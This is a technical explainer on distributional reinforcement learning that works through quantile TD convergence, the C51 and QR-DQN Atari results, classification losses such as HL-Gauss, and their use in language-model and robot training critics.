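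If the largest gap between two sets of estimates is d, one update shrinks it to at most γd. The update multiplies the returns by γ, which scales the gap by γ, and adds the reward, which moves both sets equally. It then mixes the distributions of the possible next states. Every outcome in one mixture has a partner in the other at most γd away, so no quantile of the two mixtures can differ by more than that. Finally, the learner keeps only the quantiles at its N levels, and the largest gap among these cannot exceed the largest gap among all levels.

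So each round multiplies the largest gap by γ or less. With γ = 0.9, estimates that start 10 apart are less than 1 apart after 22 rounds. The estimates approach a single fixed point wherever they start.

The average gap would not work as a measure because it can grow after mixing, as an example from Dabney and colleagues shows. A state leads to A with probability 2/3 and to B with probability 1/3, there are no rewards, and each state has two quantiles. One set of estimates has 0 and 2 at A and 3 and 5 at B. The other has 1 and 2 at A and 4 and 5 at B. The average gap is 0.5 in both A and B. After mixing, the quantiles at levels 0.25 and 0.75 are 0 and 3 for the first set and 1 and 4 for the second, so the average gap rises to 1. This happens because the new quantiles include only values where the two sets differ and leave out those where they agree. The largest gap is 1 both before and after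 mixing.

This argument covers an idealised update that averages over everything that could happen next, whereas the actual learner sees one transition at a time. Dabney and colleagues said that the sampled version converges too. But according to Rowland, Munos and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning*, the sampled updates do not approximate a contraction, and they may have several fixed points. There can be several when a distribution function has flat stretches, for the same reason that any prediction from 20 to 60 minutes was optimal for the trip at τ = 0.6. The paper nevertheless proves convergence to the fixed points with probability 1.

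The speed of convergence was unknown until this year. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning*, prove that with suitably shrinking steps, the largest error after T updates falls roughly in proportion to √(m/T), where m is the number of quantiles. Doubling m therefore requires about twice as many updates to reach the same accuracy. With a constant step size, the error falls quickly, then levels off at a value proportional to the square root of the step size.

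Few outcomes lie near an extreme quantile, so the average update towards its right value is weak, but the share of targets below it also fluctuates less. Cheng and colleagues show that these two effects largely offset each other, so the extreme quantiles need not be the bottleneck. Their theorem assumes a fixed policy, a finite number of states and rewards with a smooth density, so it does not cover an agent like QR-DQN.

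### The two-room gridworld

Dabney and colleagues first checked that quantile TD learns the right distribution in a small world of two rooms joined by a doorway. Each step has a 10% chance of moving the agent in a random direction, and otherwise a wind pushes it north. The only reward is 1 at the goal, with γ = 0.99, so the return is about 0.82 if the agent arrives after 20 steps and about 0.55 after 60. The randomness sometimes sends the agent on an extra loop, so the returns from the first room form several separate clusters.

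One experiment compared ordinary TD with quantile TD using 32 quantiles, training each for 10,000 episodes. Both learned the correct mean. The Wasserstein distance between the quantile estimates and the true distribution, itself estimated from 1,000 simulated runs, shrank during training. The experiment shows that quantile TD can learn a distribution with several peaks, but it provides no evidence that quantile TD learns a better mean.

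### The Atari scores of 2017

The Atari results made people take the claim seriously. The table gives scores across 57 games as a percentage of a human reference, using each agent's best result during training.

| Agent | Median | Mean | Games above the human score | Games above DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 79% | 228% | 24 | – |
| DQN with prioritised replay and duelling networks | 172% | 592% | 39 | 44 |
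| C51 | 178% | 701% | 40 | 50 |
| QR-DQN | 211% | 915% | 41 | 54 |

The mean, in the third column, deserves little weight because a few games dominate it. An erratum to the C51 paper corrected the episode length in one game, Atlantis, which lowered C51's mean from 1,010% to 701%. QR-DQN's mean is 214 points higher than C51's, and about a third of that lead comes from Q*bert, where QR-DQN scored 572,510 and C51 scored 23,784. The median is less sensitive to single games, and QR-DQN's median is 33 points higher than C51's and 132 points higher than DQN's.

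However, Dabney and colleagues also replaced DQN's optimiser, RMSProp, with Adam in QR-DQN, and tuned the learning rate, an Adam setting and the number of quantiles on five of the games. They didn't compare QR-DQN with a DQN trained with Adam, so their results can't separate the effect of the optimiser from that of learning the distribution.

Results on individual games also count against one early explanation. C51 did very well on Venture and Private Eye, where rewards are rare, and Bellemare and colleagues took this as a sign that value distributions are better at passing on information about rare events. But QR-DQN, which also learns a distribution, did badly on both games.

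| Game | DQN | C51 | QR-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venture | 163 | 1,520 | 44 |
| Private Eye | 147 | 15,095 | 350 |

Whatever helped C51 there was probably particular to C51.

### The statistical argument

Rowland and colleagues studied, without neural networks, how large the error in a single update can be. An update combines the average step over all possible transitions with noise that depends on which transition happened. A larger learning rate increases both.

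In ordinary TD learning, both parts grow with the size of the errors. If a flood one day makes the drive to the river take 600 minutes instead of 10, a correct estimate of −36 at home drops to −95 with α = 0.1. It then takes 39 ordinary drives to get back to within a minute of −36.

A quantile TD update depends only on the share of targets below each estimate, which is always between 0 and 1. The levels τ_i average 0.5, so the average of the estimates cannot move by more than α/2 in one update. After the flood, with α = 1, it moves by half a minute. Quantile TD can therefore use a larger learning rate in a noisy environment. Estimating a mean by averaging quantiles is much older than reinforcement learning. Rowland and colleagues trace the idea to 1920 and cite work from the 1960s that found it competitive across many distributions, especially heavy-tailed ones.

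Learning the whole return distribution also makes the steps smaller than this limit suggests. If the next state gave only one target, the share of targets below each estimate would be 0 or 1, and every step would be as large as its level allows. With many targets, the share is usually between 0 and 1, like the 0.4 in the drive to the river, so the upward and downward pushes on each estimate partly cancel.

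The same property slows learning when little is random. Suppose the true value is −1,000, the estimates start at 0 and every transition is certain. TD with α = 0.1 covers 99% of the distance in 44 updates, and with α = 1 it reaches its target in one. The average of the quantile estimates moves by at most half a unit per update at α = 1, so covering the same 99% takes at least 1,980 updates. In Rowland and colleagues' experiments, quantile TD usually had the advantage in random environments, and ordinary TD was far better in deterministic ones.

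The Atari scores are hard to explain this way because the emulator is deterministic and much of the remaining randomness comes from the agent's limited view of the game. Bellemare and colleagues also tested a version in which the emulator ignores a quarter of the agent's choices. C51 beat DQN there too, but only by 21.5% in the median game.

DQN's steps were also bounded. Dabney and colleagues note that DQN clips its gradients, which is equivalent to training with the Huber loss at κ = 1. So bounded steps alone cannot explain why QR-DQN did better. But clipping a single estimate changes the value it converges to. For the trip across town, measured in minutes, the Huber loss with κ = 1 is lowest at 20.7, close to the median and far from the mean of 36. Five outputs trained with the quantile Huber loss at the same κ converge to about 20.1, 20.3, 20.7, 59.4 and 59.8, which average 36.0. Both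 methods limit the influence of any one outcome, but only the quantiles recover the mean here. If most errors are smaller than κ, though, the Huber loss is mostly squared error, and the single estimate is close to the mean.

### The price is a bias

Ordinary TD learning converges to the true expected return. Quantile TD generally converges to something slightly different, because a finite number of quantiles does not determine the mean. If rewards lie between R_min and R_max, Rowland and colleagues prove that the error at any convergence point is at most

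(R_max − R_min) / (2m(1 − γ)²).

With a reward range of 1, γ = 0.9 and m = 100 quantiles, the error is at most 1/(200 × 0.01) = 0.5. The returns lie between 0 and 10, so this bound is 5% of their range.

In the formula, averaging m quantiles at a single state gives an error of at most the range of the returns divided by 2m, which is 10/200 = 0.05. These errors pass from state to state through the targets and add up to at most 1/(1 − γ) = 10 times that bound, or 0.5.

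The bound loosens quickly as γ approaches 1. At γ = 0.99, a common choice, 100 quantiles give a bound of 50 on returns of at most 100, which is barely informative. But this is a worst case, and if the targets at each state are symmetric around their mean, the errors above and below cancel and there is no bias. Rowland and colleagues say that a few tens of quantiles are generally enough in practice.

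The bias is a problem when outcomes are rare and extreme. If the flood happens once in 1,000 drives, it lowers the true mean by 0.59 minutes. With 200 quantiles the lowest level is 0.0025, so the floods fall below it and the estimated mean leaves them out. It would take about 500 quantiles for one of them to reflect a flood. The quantile estimate is steadier than the TD estimate partly because it excludes events that belong in the average. The bias vanishes as the number of quantiles grows, provided the rewards have a finite mean, but it does so more slowly when the tails are heavier, which is also when bounded updates help most.

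### Where quantile critics are used now

*Statistical Efficiency and Inference of Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls quantile methods "a standard paradigm" in distributional reinforcement learning. Besides balloons and racing cars, Rowland and colleagues list robotic grasping and algorithm discovery among the methods' applications. Murphy (2025) writes in *Reinforcement Learning* that when a system trains a separate policy, called the actor, the critic usually learns the distribution and the actor learns from the distribution's mean. GT Sophy's training algorithm, QR-SAC, works this way.

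Recent work mostly keeps the QR-DQN targets and changes other parts of the method. *Flow-based Policy With Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Trajectory Optimization* (2026) uses a quantile critic to guide a generative model that produces actions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Buffered Quantile Objectives* (2026) trains several quantile critics and uses their disagreement to decide what to explore. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) uses a similar ensemble to run a power grid.

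*What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) includes a variant, Truncated Quantile Critics, that deliberately lowers the mean. An agent that prefers actions with high estimates tends to pick overestimated ones, so the method discards the highest quantiles before computing targets, which a scalar critic can't do because it estimates only a single value.

Some newer critics don't compare all pairs of quantiles. *Managing Portfolios Across the Return Distribution* (2025) trains each quantile only on the quantile at the same level in the next state. This takes less computation, but the results are generally not quantiles of the return. Suppose a route crosses two bridges, each closed independently with probability 0.4, and each closure adds 40 minutes. The total delay is 0 with probability 0.36, 40 with probability 0.48 and 80 with probability 0.16, so its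 0.7-quantile is 40 minutes. The 0.7-quantile for the second bridge alone is also 40. Matching levels therefore trains the 0.7-quantile at the first bridge on a target of 40 if that bridge is open and 80 if it is closed, and the 0.7-quantile of those targets is 80. The mean is correct in this example, at 32 minutes, but the spread is too wide.

### A quantile critic for language models

Reinforcement learning is now routine in training language models, and its rewards are often wrong. *DVPO* (Zhu, Xi et al., 2025) therefore replaces the scalar critic in PPO, a widely used training algorithm, with a quantile critic. For each token the model writes, three output heads each predict 200 quantiles of the future reward, and the critic averages the three sets of predictions.

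PPO learns from the advantage, which measures how much better things turned out than the critic expected. DVPO computes an advantage at each quantile level and then averages them. The calculation involves only adding and scaling, so the result is exactly the ordinary PPO advantage computed from the critic's mean values. The policy never sees the distribution, and any benefit must come from a critic with better means. (DVPO also matches its quantiles level to level, so the spread it learns may be off.)

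They trained Qwen3-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters, on maths, science and customer-service dialogue. For maths and science, they treated the model's own majority answers as correct, which made some rewards wrong. The first two rows of the table show average accuracy over seven maths and science tests, and the third shows average accuracy over five service domains.

| Training data | Starting model | PPO | DVPO |
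|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 34.64% | 34.72% | 39.70% |
| Science | 34.64% | 37.34% | 39.63% |
| Dialogue | 86.26% | 85.20% | 86.79% |

The 5-point gain after maths training is large, but more than half of it comes from the 2024 AIME, a competition with only 30 problems, where DVPO scored 56.67% and PPO scored 36.67%. In dialogue, DVPO scored half a point higher than the model it started from.

It is also doubtful that the quantiles produced the gain. DVPO's loss has seven terms besides the quantile Huber loss, and several of them reshape the tails, compressing the low end and stretching the high end. When Zhu and colleagues set the risk weight to zero in the science experiment, accuracy fell to 36.44%, below PPO's 37.34%, even though DVPO still used the quantile critic. Accuracy also varied with the number of quantiles. It was 37.02% with 50, 38.38% with 100, 39.63% with 200 and 37.64% with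 500. Zhu and colleagues think that very fine quantiles fit the noise in the rewards. They measured all of these variants on the same tests as the main comparison and kept the settings that scored highest, which probably makes DVPO look somewhat better than it is.

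## The view that the training loss, not the distribution, brings the gain

C51 and QR-DQN both made DQN output a distribution and replaced its loss, so either change could explain their higher scores. The case that the loss is responsible rests on the proof by Lyle and colleagues, which covers learners of C51's type, and on later methods that kept C51's classification loss, dropped the distribution of returns and still improved scores.

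### How C51 learns

C51 has a histogram head with 51 bins, which are fixed return values spaced 0.4 apart from −10 to 10.

1. For each action, the network outputs 51 scores. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total.
2. The agent takes the action whose probabilities give the highest mean.
3. As in QR-DQN, training uses stored records, and an older copy of the network gives the probabilities at the next state x′ for the action with the highest mean there.
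4. Each bin value z moves to r + γz. Values that land outside the range go to its nearer end.
5. The moved values almost never coincide with the bins, so the algorithm splits the probability of each one between the two bins on either side, with more going to the nearer bin. This step is called the projection.
6. The result is the target, and the loss is the cross-entropy between it and the network's prediction for x and the action taken.

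Bellemare and colleagues varied the number of bins on five games and found that more bins always helped. They also tried a version with only two bins, at −10 and 10. Two bins cannot describe the shape of a distribution, because the mean alone determines the probability of each bin. A mean of 2, for example, gives the upper bin a probability of 0.6. This version still beat DQN in three of the five games. Five games are too few to settle much, but the advantage in those three cannot have come from predicting more than the mean.

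### Two learners with the same experience

Lyle and colleagues compared two learners, one that stores a mean for each state and one that stores probabilities on fixed bins. Both start with the same means and receive the same states, actions and rewards in the same order, so any later difference in their means must come from the update rules.

The distributional learner builds its target as in steps 4 and 5 of C51. It then mixes the target into its old estimate:

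new probabilities = (1 − α) · old probabilities + α · target probabilities.

The proof follows the mean through each operation. Moving the bin values from z to r + γz turns a mean of V(x′) into r + γV(x′). The projection takes a value y between neighbouring bins a and b and gives a the share (b − y)/(b − a) and b the share (y − a)/(b − a). The mean of the two shares is

[a(b − y) + b(y − a)] / (b − a) = y,

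so the projection leaves the mean where it was. Finally, the mean of a mixture is the same mixture of the means. The new mean is therefore

(1 − α) · V(x) + α · (r + γV(x′)),

which is the ordinary TD update. If the two learners agree before an update, they agree after it, and so they agree after every update.

On the trip across town, the scalar agent changed its estimate at home from −30 to −30.4 after one ten-minute drive to the river, with α = 0.1 and no discounting. The table shows the same update for a distributional learner with bins at −60, −40, −20 and 0.

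| | −60 | −40 | −20 | 0 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate at the river | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | −24 |
| Target for home | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | −34 |
| Old estimate at home | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −30 |
| New estimate at home | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0 | −30.4 |

The reward of −10 shifts the river's values of −40 and −20 to −50 and −30. Each new value lies halfway between two bins, so its probability splits evenly between them. The new mean is −30.4, as before.

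The proof rules out some popular explanations in the settings it covers. Distributional learning cannot make the means less noisy, because the two learners have the same means on every possible sequence of events. It also cannot help an agent that acts on those means, because both learners make the same choices.

### Where the two learners part

The proof requires bins that cover every possible return. If a flood makes the drive to the river take 600 minutes, all the target's probability lands on the last bin, −60, and the estimate at home moves from −30 to −33. Ordinary TD would move it to −89.4. The distributional estimate moves less only because its bins cannot represent a return below −60. C51 does not meet the requirement either, because with rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, returns can be anywhere from −100 to 100, far outside its range.

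Neural networks learn by gradient descent rather than by mixing tables, so the result also depends on the loss and on which numbers the gradient adjusts. Lyle and colleagues used the squared Cramér distance, which is the integral of the squared difference between two distribution functions, much like the CRPS. If the learner adjusts the values of the distribution function, gradient descent on this loss is the same as the mixing update, and the means stay equal. If it adjusts the probabilities directly, the means can differ.

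Their counterexample has bins at 0, 1 and 2. The learner gives each bin a probability of 1/3, and the target gives 0 and 2 a probability of 1/2 each. Both distributions have a mean of 1, so ordinary TD would change nothing. A gradient step on the probabilities lowers the middle one by α/3 and leaves the other two unchanged. The probabilities no longer add up to 1, and the mean falls to 1 − α/3.

C51's combination of softmax and cross-entropy can also move the predicted mean when it already equals the target mean. Suppose the bins are −60, −40 and −20, the predicted probabilities are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, and the target probabilities are 0.4, 0 and 0.6. Both means are −36. One gradient step on the scores with a learning rate of 1 raises the outer two by 0.2 and lowers the middle one by 0.4, which changes the predicted mean to about −35.1. So C51 does not learn the same means as DQN, but there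 is no mathematical reason its means should be better.

With a linear model in place of a table, the equality still holds if the learner adjusts the distribution function and its predicted probabilities always add up to 1, which a linear model does not guarantee. *A Finite Sample Analysis of Distributional TD Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) changes the algorithm so that the probabilities do add up to 1, then proves bounds on the number of samples needed that match those for ordinary linear TD. As far as these bounds show, a linear learner can learn the distribution without extra data, but it does not learn the mean any faster.

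### What happened with tables, linear models and networks

Lyle and colleagues then tested the learners in a 12 × 12 gridworld with a separate entry for every state and action. The learner that adjusted the distribution function performed identically to an ordinary scalar learner when both used the same random seed. The learner that adjusted the probabilities did better on some seeds and worse on others. In a three-state world, it fell behind as training went on, and some of its probabilities became negative.

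For the linear case they used two standard control tasks. In CartPole the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright, and in Acrobot it swings a jointed pendulum above a set height. Each agent received a fixed list of features and trained only a linear layer on top of them. The agents were

- DQN-lite, which predicts means with squared error;
- C51-lite, with softmax and cross-entropy;
- S51-lite, which has no softmax and minimises the squared Cramér distance, in one version that adjusts the distribution function and another that adjusts the probabilities.

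DQN-lite learned fastest on CartPole, and its lead was larger on Acrobot. The S51 version that adjusts the probabilities did much worse than the rest. With fewer features, the distributional agents did poorly, while DQN-lite could still perform both tasks (with 80 features instead of 624 on CartPole). According to the proof, one version of S51-lite should have matched DQN-lite. Lyle and colleagues attribute the gap to starting weights that did not make the probabilities add up to 1.

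The ranking changed when a two-layer network learned the features along with the outputs. C51 generally did better than DQN, although both ended at the same level. S51 did worse than C51, and far worse on Acrobot.

S51 and C51 both learn a distribution, so that alone cannot explain why one did well and the other badly. They differ in both the softmax and the loss, so this experiment cannot separate the effects of the two. C51-lite also used the softmax and cross-entropy loss but still performed worse than DQN-lite, so C51's advantage seems to depend on a network that learns its own features. Lyle and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes mainly from better learning in the earlier layers, together with the softmax. Two small control tasks are weak evidence for this, especially since the researchers chose each agent's learning rate by its performance.

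### Quantile updates fall outside the proof

The proof works because the categorical update is linear in the probabilities. *Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains that a quantile learner instead moves its values towards quantiles of the target distribution, and that a quantile of a mixture is not generally the mixture of the quantiles. If one route always takes 20 minutes and another always takes 60, a traveller who takes the first route on 60% of trips has a median time of 20 minutes, whereas the weighted average of the two medians is 36.

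This is why the average of the five quantile estimates at home could move from −36 to −35.9 after a drive whose targets averaged exactly −36. Ordinary TD would have kept the estimate at −36, and so would a categorical learner with a wide enough range. Rowland and colleagues make the same distinction between the two kinds of learner, so the equivalence result doesn't weaken their case for quantiles in noisy environments, but it does weaken the older idea that learning any distribution improves the mean.

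### A classification loss for a single number

In *Improving Regression Performance with Distributional Losses*, Imani and White (2018) trained networks on ordinary regression data, outside reinforcement learning. They turned each outcome into a small histogram and fitted it with cross-entropy. They chose the histogram's shape, so it contained no information about how random the outcome was. The method still improved the accuracy of the predicted mean, which they attributed to easier optimisation. Farebrother and colleagues later trained critics the same way and reported better scores than with squared error or C51.

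In a critic, the method converts the ordinary TD target, r + γV(x′), from a single number into probabilities on bins. The crudest of several ways to do this puts all the probability on the nearest bin, which can cause large errors in TD learning. Suppose a route consists of many four-minute legs and the bins are ten minutes apart. One leg from the end, the target is −4, which rounds to 0. Two legs from the end, the target is −4 + 0 = −4, which also rounds to 0. Every state on the route therefore gets a value of 0, however long the route is.

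The two-hot target avoids this by splitting the probability between the two neighbouring bins, as C51's projection does. A target of −4 puts 0.6 on the bin at 0 and 0.4 on the bin at −10, so the mean is still −4. *Rectifying Regression in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead proposes multiplying the indicator for the chosen bin by the target value, so that the classification loss recovers the exact mean.

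HL-Gauss, the version that Imani and White recommend, draws a bell curve with standard deviation σ around the target y. Each bin receives the part of the curve that lies within it. For a bin centred at z with width w, that is

Φ((z + w/2 − y)/σ) − Φ((z − w/2 − y)/σ),

where Φ is the distribution function of the standard bell curve. The network's prediction is again the mean of its histogram. Farebrother and colleagues set σ to 0.75 bin widths, which spreads the probability over about six bins.

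To compare the three targets, suppose the drive to the river takes 12 minutes one day and the estimates at the river correctly give a return of −10 with probability 0.6 and −50 with probability 0.4. The scalar target for home is −12 − 26 = −38. The bins are ten minutes wide, so σ is 7.5.

| Bin | C51 | Two-hot | HL-Gauss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −70 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.000 |
| −60 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.012 |
| −50 | 0 | 0 | 0.164 |
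| −40 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.480 |
| −30 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.303 |
| −20 | 0.48 | 0 | 0.040 |
| −10 | 0 | 0 | 0.001 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.000 |
| Mean | −38 | −38 | −38 |

The three targets have the same mean, but only C51's has separate peaks for the open and the closed bridge. The other two have a single lump around −38, where no trip ends. (The two-hot formula that Farebrother and colleagues print has the weights the wrong way round. Used as printed, it would give a mean of −32.)

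A critic trained on two-hot or HL-Gauss targets learns some distribution, because its targets vary from one visit to the next. Rowland and colleagues describe two-hot learning as a one-step version of C51. At the river, the next step ends the trip with a reward of −10 or −50, so even a two-hot critic learns two peaks there. At home, the next step is always the same ten-minute drive, followed by an estimate of −26, so the critic learns a single value of −36 and cannot give the chance of a 60-minute trip. If a two-hot or HL-Gauss critic matches or beats C51, then the gain did not come from learning the distribution of the full return.

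### Why the gradients stay bounded

With softmax and cross-entropy, the derivative of the loss with respect to the score for bin i is fᵢ − pᵢ, the predicted probability minus the target probability. The absolute differences sum to at most 2 over the bins, however far the prediction is from the outcome. With squared error, the corresponding factor is the error, which has no upper limit. Imani and White prove that the size of the gradient for the whole network is at most a common constant times these factors. They connect this bound to a known result that stochastic gradient descent has better guarantees on new data when the loss has smaller gradients.

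*XQC* (2025) proves a similar contrast for the derivatives with respect to the outputs. Gradient descent is slow when a loss curves much more sharply in some directions than in others. Under its assumptions, the paper also proves that the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest is bounded for cross-entropy with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) but not for squared error.

Bounded gradients cannot be the whole explanation, though, because DQN's gradients were bounded too. Rescaling the outcomes also removes much of the difference. If outcomes and predictions both lie between 0 and 1, the squared-error factor is at most 1, which is below the limit for cross-entropy. Imani and White say the factor can be much larger even with outcomes scaled this way, but that requires predictions well outside the range. The advantage seems more plausible in reinforcement learning, where the scale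 of the targets can change during training. If an agent's returns rise from about 1 to about 100, its squared-error gradients can grow a hundredfold, while the limit on cross-entropy gradients stays the same.

### How smoothing uses the order of the bins

HL-Gauss targets make cross-entropy more sensitive to how far misplaced probability is from the target. Suppose two networks both put 0.1 on each of the bins at −40 and −30. The first puts 0.6 on −50 and the second puts 0.6 on 0, and both spread the remaining 0.2 evenly over the other five bins. For a target of −38, both have a two-hot loss of 2.30. With the HL-Gauss target, the first network's loss is 2.06 and the second's is 2.50, because that target has some probability on −50 and almost none on 0.

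The HL-Gauss target probability falls quickly with distance from the observed value and is practically zero beyond about three standard deviations, so the loss hardly distinguishes a miss of 40 minutes from a miss of 400.

Smoothing also lets the network match its target with finite scores. A softmax gives a bin exactly zero probability only if the bin's score is infinitely low, so training on a two-hot target keeps pushing down the scores of the empty bins. An HL-Gauss target avoids this because it puts a little probability in every bin.

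Label smoothing is commonly used to reduce overfitting in ordinary classification, where the classes have no order, and HL-Gauss might help only for the same reason. Farebrother and colleagues think the order of the bins also matters, because the best amount of smoothing in their tests did not depend on the number of bins.

### The cost of a fixed range

Chang, Osa and Harada (2026), in *Learning the Supports for Categorical Critic in Reinforcement Learning*, describe how a histogram's preset range can distort the mean. If the range is too narrow, it cuts off part of the bell curve and shifts the mean. In the example above, the bins cover −75 to 5. A target of −70 lies inside that range, but the curve around it loses a quarter of its area on the left, and after rescaling the mean is −66.3. If the range is too wide for the number of bins, each bin is coarse. This does little harm to HL-Gauss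 away from the edges. Imani, Luedemann and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Histogram Loss in Regression*, prove that coarse bins shift the mean by at most half a bin width, and in the table above the shift is negligible.

A wide histogram range also weakens the link between the classification loss and the error in the mean. If the bins span a range R, the predicted and target means differ by at most R · d, where d is the share of probability that must move to turn the predicted histogram into the target. By Pinsker's inequality, d is at most √(k/2), where k is the amount by which the cross-entropy exceeds its minimum. With k = 0.02, the means differ by at most 7 minutes if the range is 70 minutes, but the bound rises to 70 minutes if the range is 700 minutes.

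Imani and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for regression, and Chang and colleagues extend it to TD targets. Chang and colleagues also let the network learn the two ends of the range during training, since the returns of a poor early policy can differ greatly from those of a good one. Their method matched HL-Gauss with a preset range on most continuous-control tasks and beat it on several, most clearly on those with simulated humanoids.

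### Binned critics in current systems

Researchers now use these critics beyond Atari. *Start Classifying* (2026) uses HL-Gauss critics in reinforcement learning for language models, where DVPO used quantiles. Robotics researchers also use them to train vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements.

π*0.6 (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, describes one such system. Its critic is a vision-language network with about 670 million parameters and 201 output bins. Each time step gives a reward of −1, and a failed attempt ends with a large extra penalty, so the return at any point in a successful attempt is minus the number of steps remaining. The researchers divide returns by the length of the longest attempt at each task, which puts them between −1 and 0. They assign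 each return to a single bin and train the critic with cross-entropy.

The critic learns from complete attempts rather than from its own later estimates, so rounding errors cannot build up as they did on the route of four-minute legs. A bin is about 0.005 wide, so if the longest attempt took 500 seconds, the rounding error would be little more than a second.

Because its targets are complete returns, this critic learns the distribution of returns in its data, including the chance of failure. The system then keeps only the mean. Suppose the critic estimates that a robot folding a shirt needs 100 more steps, and 50 steps later it estimates 30. The advantage is −50 − 30 + 100 = 20, so the robot is 20 steps ahead of the first estimate. If the advantage exceeds a threshold for the task, the system labels that stretch of movement "Advantage: positive", and otherwise "Advantage: negative". The policy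 trains on both kinds of stretch, and this binary label is the only information it gets from the critic's distribution. At run time, the policy receives the positive label as an input.

The method more than doubled successful attempts per hour on the hardest tasks, folding varied laundry and making espresso. But the baselines change how the policy learns and keep the same critic loss, so the result does not show that training the critic on bins works better than training it with squared error.

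In *Value as Memory*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) train one critic on both kinds of target. They start with successful human demonstrations, using Gaussian labels centred on the fraction of the task completed, then switch to C51's projected targets, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. Distributions are convenient when a person takes over from a struggling robot, because the histogram can mix a target that treats the attempt up to that point as a failure with one that follows it to its eventual outcome. Here too the policy uses only means. It takes the critic's recent means as an extra input, which helps it tell apart moments that look alike but come at different stages of the task.

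The table gives success rates on three real-robot tasks, averaged over the last three versions of each policy. RECAP is Physical Intelligence's training method.

| Method | Box assembly | Laundry folding | Magnetic bus assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value as Memory | 96.7% | 88.9% | 76.7% |
| The same without the critic's means as input | 81.7% | 48.9% | 43.3% |
| RECAP | 71.7% | 64.4% | 43.3% |

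The full system beat RECAP on every task. Without the means as an extra input to the policy, it averaged 58% against RECAP's 60%, so the lead came from that input and not from the C51-style targets.

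## Tests in reinforcement learning: the distribution, the loss or the noise

C51 changed several things about DQN at once, and later experiments tested these changes separately. On Atari, an agent trained with a classification loss beat C51 without learning the return distribution. In small environments without neural networks, learning the return distribution gave better estimates of the mean return, but only when there was enough noise.

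### Atari, one change at a time

Farebrother and colleagues trained each agent on 60 Atari games for 200 million frames per game, with five random seeds. At each step, the emulator had a 25% chance of repeating the previous action instead of taking the new one. The DQN baseline used the Adam optimiser, as QR-DQN had. Earlier work had found that Adam narrows the gap between DQN and distributional agents, which made this a stronger baseline.

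They compared agents by the interquartile mean of their scores, which averages the runs that remain after leaving out the highest and lowest quarters.

| Agent | Output | Loss | Target | Result against DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | one number | squared error | scalar | – |
| DQN with softmax | histogram | squared error | scalar | no gain |
| Two-hot | histogram | cross-entropy | scalar, split over two bins | worse |
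| C51 | histogram | cross-entropy | return distribution | better |
| HL-Gauss | histogram | cross-entropy | scalar, smoothed over about six bins | best |

HL-Gauss scored higher than squared error in about three-quarters of the games, and at least 10% higher in half of them. It also beat C51, although its targets contain no more information about random returns than the usual scalar. An agent can therefore get gains as large as C51's without modeling the return distribution.

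A softmax trained with squared error did no better than plain DQN, so the softmax is not enough without cross-entropy. Lyle and colleagues had suggested that the softmax was part of the reason for C51's success. It keeps predictions inside the range of the bins, which might stabilise training.

The two-hot result is harder to fit into this account. Two-hot and C51 had the same network, bins, loss and learning rate, and differed only in their targets. C51 did better than squared error and two-hot did worse, so modelling the return distribution did help in this comparison. Farebrother and colleagues think two-hot did badly because it puts all the probability on two bins, whereas C51 and HL-Gauss spread it more widely. If so, the return distribution helped C51 by smoothing its targets, and HL-Gauss gets the same benefit from a bell curve.

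"Stop Regressing" tested smoothing on 13 games, with 21 to 201 bins and bell curves from 0.25 to 2 bin widths wide. Many of these settings beat two-hot, which supports smoothing as the explanation without proving it. A more direct test would be to add the same smoothing to C51's targets and see whether learning the return distribution still makes a difference.

The loss may not account for the whole gap between the classification agents and DQN, because those agents started from C51's usual settings, which include a learning rate four times DQN's.

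HL-Gauss again came first and C51 second when the agents learned from recorded games without playing. The recordings covered 17 games and contained a tenth of the experience that earlier DQN agents had collected on them. Training included a penalty on high estimates for actions missing from the data. The squared-error agent got worse as training went on, while the HL-Gauss and C51 agents generally stayed stable.

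### Nine small environments

Rowland and colleagues compared quantile TD with ordinary TD using a fixed policy and no neural network, so the only task was to estimate each state's expected return. They combined three kinds of movement with three kinds of reward to make nine environments.

- **Movement:** a fixed cycle through 10 states; 20 states that each lead at random to one of six states; or 20 states that can each lead to any state, with random probabilities.
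- **Reward:** a fixed amount for each state; the same with bell-curve noise; or the same with lopsided exponential noise.

Both kinds of noise had a standard deviation of 1, as did the fixed amounts across states, so the noise was about as large as the differences between states.

Every estimate started at 0, with γ = 0.9, and each learner made 1,000 updates. The researchers tried 40 learning rates for each method, repeated every configuration 1,000 times and measured the mean squared error against the true values. At the best learning rates, quantile TD with 128 quantiles had the lower error in all eight environments with randomness. In two of these, the rewards were fixed and only the movement was random, so quantile TD can have the lower error even without random rewards.

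In the ninth environment, which has a fixed cycle and fixed rewards, ordinary TD was far better. A learning rate of 1 is ideal there because every target is exact given the next estimate. The learner goes around the cycle 100 times in 1,000 updates, and each lap multiplies the largest error by 0.9 or less, so at most 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%, of the starting error remains. Quantile TD cannot reduce its error this quickly because its steps are bounded.

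Practitioners can't pick the learning rate by the true error. But a learning rate that was too high hurt quantile TD much less than it hurt ordinary TD, so quantile TD may also be the safer choice in a noisy environment when they can't tune the rate that precisely.

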